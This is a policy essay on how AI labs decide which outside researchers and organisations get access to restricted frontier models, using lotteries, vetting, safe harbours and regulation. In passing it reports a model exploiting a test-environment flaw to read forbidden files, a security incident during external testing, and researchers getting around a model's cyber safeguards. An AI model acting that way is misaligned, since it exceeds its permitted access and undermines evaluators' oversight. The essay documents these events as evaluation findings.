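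Anthropic was more likely following a US government policy than punishing a critic, although the timing might suggest punishment. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The policy could explain Anthropic's decision only if it was already in force on 1 September.

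That explanation leaves some questions unanswered. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week as Mythos 5.1, though the US government may have finished with Astra sooner. Ticong also points out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though a US review had limited that model to selected US organisations too.

The White House has since withdrawn its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, so the unwelcome finding had not ended their cooperation, and Anthropic was willing to discuss it publicly.

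The episode proves that even a well-funded government tester can lose access without a public reason or any way to appeal, but it does not prove retaliation. It also shows that a government can have its own interest in who studies a company's models, because it may want to keep the models from foreigners.

A lottery would not have helped AISI, because Britain has only one such institute and a lottery needs several candidates to choose from. A permanent tester needs a commitment or a law that guarantees it access to each new model. The Next Web reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the news by calling on governments to make independent safety testing mandatory.

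### The companies' case for choosing

Companies have good reasons to want a say in who gets access. Their staff can support only a few outside teams in depth. Some of what those teams need is confidential, and a company can't reasonably send its internal security information to 100 people drawn at random.

Outside testers can also do damage, so a company that gives them a model without safeguards needs to know that they can contain it. During the July tests, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Ticong, Anthropic said that both the model's behaviour and failures in security controls had contributed to the incident, and it paused some external cyber evaluations.

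Company staff may also know best which questions matter. They have seen how the model behaved in training and know which safeguards are new, so they can point a tester to a likely weakness that the tester might otherwise take months to find.

Researchers chosen by a company can still find faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 discloses that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in the outside evaluators, so readers can't tell what other researchers would have found.

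Staff shortages and confidentiality justify limiting the number of places and requiring testers to be competent and discreet, but they don't explain why the company should choose among the people who meet those requirements. The company's knowledge of the model is a better reason to let it choose, although Mozilla notes that internal teams can miss flaws because they are so familiar with a system's design.

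A lab could therefore split its places. With 100 to give, it might choose 30 researchers to work on questions it wants answered and let an outside body allocate the other 70. It would have to say publicly which researchers it had chosen itself.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue researchers who test its model in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Under a technical one, it would not close their accounts for doing so.

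A safe harbour would help people who already have access, including anyone who pays for it. It would also make a red-teamer's free credits more useful at no extra cost to the company. Mozilla found that the safe harbours companies offered in 2024 might be too weak to stop legal risk from deterring researchers. It also recommended a fast appeals process for researchers who lose their accounts.

If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can still treat a hostile researcher more strictly than a friendly one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or at least commit to a transparent appeals process. Neither step would add places to a restricted programme or give anyone access to a model that is not on sale.

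### Independent reviewers and regulators

An independent body can choose the researchers instead. Facebook tried this with Social Science One, a partnership with academics that it announced in 2018. A US research council organised peer review of the proposals, and in 2019 more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions were selected without Facebook's involvement.

Although the selection was independent, Facebook still controlled the supply of data. It took far longer than planned to deliver the data, citing privacy, and some of the charities funding the research gave up waiting. In 2021 the company admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. An AI company that lets outsiders choose which researchers get access could likewise delay that access, or provide a weaker model than it promised.

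European law goes further for social media. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from a very large platform. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and need it to study a serious risk to society. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge. If they qualify, the platform has to provide the data.

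The company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides, so the company can protect real secrets without having a veto over its critics.

Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model isn't covered just because companies sell access to it. Mozilla argued that the article could cover AI built into a large platform. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot assistant. If the request succeeded, they would get data about the product, but they would not get free runs of the model or a version without safeguards.

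The article also provides no funding. Everyone who meets the conditions qualifies for access, which works because a second researcher can usually study the same data at little extra cost. Places on a supervised AI programme would run out, but a regulator could check applicants in the same way and then hold a draw among those who qualified.

Mozilla warned that defining researchers by affiliation can exclude people at organisations that also campaign. That matters for AI safety, where some of the sharpest critics work at advocacy groups. A regulator could judge the project rather than the employer, and hold these critics to the same standards of method and security as everyone else.

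### The European code for AI models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in its final form in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations of models that could pose the most serious risks before releasing them, with some exceptions.

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information. A company may go without evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

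After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish suitable criteria for judging evaluators' applications. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules by taking legal action or cutting off access. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

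These terms address several of the 2024 complaints. A signatory that closed an evaluator's account over an embarrassing but responsible paper would break its commitment. But each company still writes and applies its own criteria, and the code doesn't define how many evaluators are adequate. If 40 qualified teams apply and the company accepts four, it can choose the four it likes best. The code also doesn't entitle any particular body to a place, so a company could comply and still exclude AISI.

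### Published access procedures

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed that companies commit to rules for access before a dispute arises. A company would test what its model can do with each kind of access, such as chat or fine-tuning, and assess the aims and skills of each group of users. It would then state the conditions for granting or withdrawing each kind of access, and publish a summary.

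Kembery and Reed wanted terms such as "research organisation" defined precisely enough for an outside watchdog to see when a company had broken its own rules. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties, but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted.

They were mainly concerned with misuse, but the same method would help critics. If Anthropic had published a rule on when AISI receives each model and what can suspend that arrangement, outsiders would have known whether the Mythos 5.1 decision followed the rule or broke it.

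A published procedure does little to constrain a company if its wording is vague. A clause allowing the company to withdraw access "for security reasons" would cover almost any withdrawal. Kembery and Reed themselves warn that a poorly implemented policy could reduce support for legislation without making access decisions more responsible.

### Who sets the threshold

A lottery stops the company from picking friendly researchers out of the pool, but the company can still decide who enters it. Suppose 400 of the company's 1,000 applicants deserve to enter the pool, and 100 of those have published findings that embarrassed the company. The table shows how many of the 100 places these critics would win on average if an outside body ran a fair draw.

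| Who decides which applicants enter the draw | Critics in the draw | Others in the draw | Places won by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | 100 | 300 | 25 |
| Independent panel, with ten critics excluded on security grounds | 90 | 300 | 23 |
| Company staff, who pass one critic in five | 20 | 300 | 6 |
| Company staff, who pass only 100 people | 5 | 95 | 5 |

In the last row, the draw decides nothing, as happened in two rounds of New Zealand's Explorer Grants. In the third row, chance decides most of the outcomes, yet critics still lose three-quarters of the places they should have won. A lottery like this could be worse than open sponsor choice, because the public draw would make a biased selection look impartial.

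Bias against critics in the company's screening can be hard to detect from outside, because staff might reject a critic's proposal as vague or unready, and any single rejection could be right. An independent panel could check by re-judging a random sample of rejected applications with the names removed. If it passed a much larger share of the critics' applications than of the others, the company would have to explain why.

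The company needs a way to keep out people who might misuse a dangerous model. It could raise a specific objection, as platforms can under Article 40, and an outside body with access to the confidential evidence could decide whether to uphold it. The organiser would then publish how many objections the company made and how many were upheld.

Researchers are also better protected after they win access if the company controls neither the threshold nor the draw. Suppose a company chooses its own researchers and renews access for half of those whose results it likes but only a tenth of those whose results it dislikes. Publishing a damaging result then lowers a researcher's chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. If an independent panel instead passes good proposals regardless of what applicants found last time, and one in four wins the draw, a researcher with a good proposal has a 25% chance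 whether or not the company liked the earlier results.

An independent panel would provide much of this protection even if it simply chose the best proposals. The draw also protects against bias in the panel itself. In a small field, some members will have worked for the company or hope to, and passing a friend's proposal into the draw helps the friend less than ranking it first. Members who only pass or fail proposals also have to say which requirement a rejected applicant missed, and the applicant can dispute that more easily than a place in a ranking.

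The company would still own the model. Social Science One shows that independent selection achieves little if the company can delay or reduce what the selected researchers receive. An AI company could reduce that risk by transferring a year's credits to the outside body before the draw and specifying in advance the models, level of access and start date.

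## Models too dangerous for open access

A lottery for a restricted model could lead to enormous damage if the winner wanted to attack hospitals, whereas a lab whose lottery gives ordinary API credits to a careless researcher loses perhaps $1,000. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet applicants before giving them versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in some of Anthropic's decisions.

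### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so permission was a bigger barrier than money for most organisations outside the project.

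A place could be very valuable. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But Anthropic had picked partners with a lot of important code, so a typical applicant would probably find fewer flaws. A place is also less valuable to an organisation that can't fix the flaws it finds. By June, Anthropic thought checking, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them.

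Anthropic chose the partners itself. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more partners in industries such as power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to more than 200 companies and governments by Axios's count.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose the new partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders couldn't check how consistently it applied these criteria or whether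 lobbying had influenced its choices.

### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for all users, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

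The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same software flaws.

Some partners could still use the older Mythos Preview, including two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

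On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other US and foreign partners. Even if Anthropic had picked its partners by lottery or through an independent panel, the foreign ones would have faced the same uncertainty.

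### From invitation to verification

Companies have since moved towards programmes that organisations can apply to join. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer guardrails. Those approved could use it to look for bugs, study malware and analyse how attacks worked.

Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applications on 6 October, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Until then, only some verified US organisations could use it, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and at higher tiers Anthropic blocks fewer requests but requires stricter identity and security checks.

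| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Who reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Security monitoring, responding to attacks, analysing malware | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks on computer systems | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Work that needs the fewest blocks; Glasswing members move here | Anthropic with the US government |

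Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe their security work, prove who they are and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if its main business is not defence against attacks, if Anthropic can't confirm its identity, or if it works in a country where someone could divert its access or force the organisation to share it. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can narrow or withdraw access later, and the rules include no appeal.

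These criteria are much clearer than those for Glasswing in April. Anthropic has set no limit on numbers, so everyone who meets the criteria gets access. Participants normally pay for what they use, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices for the latest version of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. As long as Anthropic can admit everyone who qualifies, it needs neither a ranking nor a lottery. Places are most likely to run short in the top tier, where each application takes time from both company staff and government officials.

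Access for biologists has developed in a similar way. By August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme specific to their field.

OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services to selected life science institutions that already have service agreements with it. It considers their governance, biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. An agreement gives OpenAI terms it can enforce, but requiring one excludes careful university laboratories that aren't customers.

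### Where academic and safety researchers stood

None of the cybersecurity programmes mainly benefited academic or safety researchers. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the software they protected, and in June it listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to add next. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Mythos models, had no guaranteed place.

Independent researchers can now apply to Anthropic's programme, but only for the lowest tier. A researcher who needs Red Team Access must belong to an approved organisation. Anthropic also designed the programme for people defending software, so it is unclear whether someone who wants to study why Mythos itself misbehaves would qualify.

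Researchers can do some of this work without Mythos. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a researcher studying whether the model gives honest answers about history could use Fable. Anthropic also planned to let outside researchers report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. But researchers can't use Fable to learn how the model behaves without those safeguards, which they would most need to know if someone stole the model.

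Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their code and return only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. This is a safer way to serve many defenders because, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains, the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. A hospital that only wants its software repaired therefore doesn't need scarce direct access, but a safety researcher usually does, because it is hard to study a model without prompting it.

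### Why merit review can't replace vetting

Vetting staff try to find out whether applicants would misuse the model or let others steal it, while merit reviewers judge how much good the proposed work would do. Vetting should not depend on merit, so a trustworthy team with a dull plan should pass, and a team that shares one password among 30 people should fail even if it is brilliant.

A lab should not combine merit and vetting into a single score, because a better research plan doesn't make a shared password any safer. Merit review would offer little protection on its own, since a person who means harm can write an excellent proposal, but a lab still needs it because vetting can't show which of two honest applicants would make better use of a place. Anthropic's AI for Science programme assesses applicants on both.

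Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and ten of them mean harm. Vetting stops eight of the ten but also wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 honest applicants. That leaves 893 people, two of whom mean harm. If the lab draws 100 of them at random, it will admit an average of 0.22 people who mean harm, compared with one if it drew from all 1,000. Vetting lowers the chance of admitting at least one from about 65% to about 21%.

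A full lottery is unsuitable for this kind of model because one malicious winner could cause a disaster. Even 21% may be too high, so the lab still has to watch how winners use the model. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

Of the 107 people the lab rejects in this example, 99 are honest, so a rejection is weak evidence of bad intentions. The lab has little incentive to correct these mistakes, because it still has 891 honest applicants for 100 places. The people wrongly rejected may also be mainly those whose backgrounds are hard to check. If 80 of the 99 came from a group of 200 honest independent and foreign researchers, the lab would shut out 40% of that group, compared with 2.4% of other honest applicants. A lottery held after the screening can't help them, but an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision could.

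As with small credits, the lab could vet applicants in random order and stop once 100 had passed. It would check about 112 people instead of 1,000 without changing the risk. This could help where each check is slow, as in Anthropic's top tier.

### Is a draw after vetting defensible?

A draw treats vetted applicants equally, which is fair if the lab can't tell whose work is more valuable. It also makes lobbying less useful, because a call from the chief executive can't improve a vetted organisation's chances. This gives the lab some protection from pressure, since it can tell a large customer that it has no power to move anyone up the list. Axios points out that selective access helps AI companies make money as well as keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, so outsiders have reason to worry that labs will favour good customers.

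Lobbyists could still try to influence the vetting standard. A draw is also a poor way to allocate places when some applicants matter far more than others. Suppose ten of the 893 vetted applicants maintain software on which 100 million people depend. In an equal draw for 100 places, each has an 11% chance, so on average about nine of the ten would miss out, which is clearly a mistake even without precise scores.

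Some defenders also can't wait for the next lottery. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. If the lab held a draw only every six months, an organisation that applied just after a draw might get access only after attackers had a similar model.

The number of places also matters. A lab that finds more money can award ordinary credits to more researchers, but each extra researcher given access to a dangerous model adds some risk.

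| Places filled by a draw after vetting | Ill-intentioned winners, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 21% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 893 | 2 | 100% |

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much damage a malicious winner could do. If that winner would do 100 times as much harm as an average honest winner does good, the expected harm per place is 0.22 times that good, and the draw is worthwhile. If the harm is 1,000 times that good, the expected harm per place is 2.2 times the good, and the draw would do more harm than good whether it had ten places or 500. The lab should then admit only people whose work is worth more than 2.2 times the average, even if that leaves places empty.

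A lottery is much easier to defend for a model that finds software flaws than for one that could help someone start a pandemic. The lab needs a minimum standard of merit as well as vetting, because a weak project adds as much risk as a strong one.

### Reserving some places and drawing the rest

The lab can give places directly to applicants with an obviously urgent need and draw lots only among the others. If it admits the ten organisations with 100 million users each, 90 places remain for 883 applicants. Their chance of getting a place falls from 11.2% to 10.2%, a small reduction that is worth accepting to ensure that the most important software gets attention.

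Reserved places could also protect researchers, who would otherwise compete with hundreds of companies. Suppose the lab keeps 50 places for urgent defence, ten for permanent testers such as government institutes, and 40 for academic and independent researchers. If 200 researchers pass vetting and the minimum standard, a draw among them gives each a one-in-five chance, compared with one in nine in a draw open to all. A draw suits this group fairly well because their projects are hard to rank, few are urgent, and the lab has an interest in avoiding its critics.

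If the lab decides who deserves a reserved place only after reading the applications, applicants will lobby for those places instead. The lab should publish in advance the number of reserved places and the criteria for getting one, such as how many people depend on the applicant's software and whether the applicant has staff to repair it. Any reserved places that nobody qualifies for can go into the lottery.

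The lab may also have to look for the neediest defenders instead of waiting for them to apply. When it launched a programme for critical infrastructure in October, Anthropic (2026) noted that those defending it and open-source developers were severely short of resources. A small water company may have nobody free to apply or lobby for access. The programme includes on-site engineers, whose time is limited. If 300 similar water companies wanted help and the engineers could visit only 30, a lottery would be a reasonable way to choose.

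As with credits, each applicant should get only one entry, and the lab should count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one applicant. Anthropic already asks each organisation to apply only once. Repeated applications would weaken the vetting as well as the draw. If each check independently has an 80% chance of catching a malicious applicant, someone who applies three times has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The lab should therefore keep a record of refusals and let honest applicants appeal instead of reapplying.

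Winners must not be able to pass their access to people the lab hasn't vetted. Anthropic requires organisations to get approval before they use the programme to do security work for customers, and to apply separately for each service. A lab should also vet an organisation again if its ownership changes. Dragos, one of the companies that kept access to Mythos Preview in June, was then being bought by the consulting firm Accenture.
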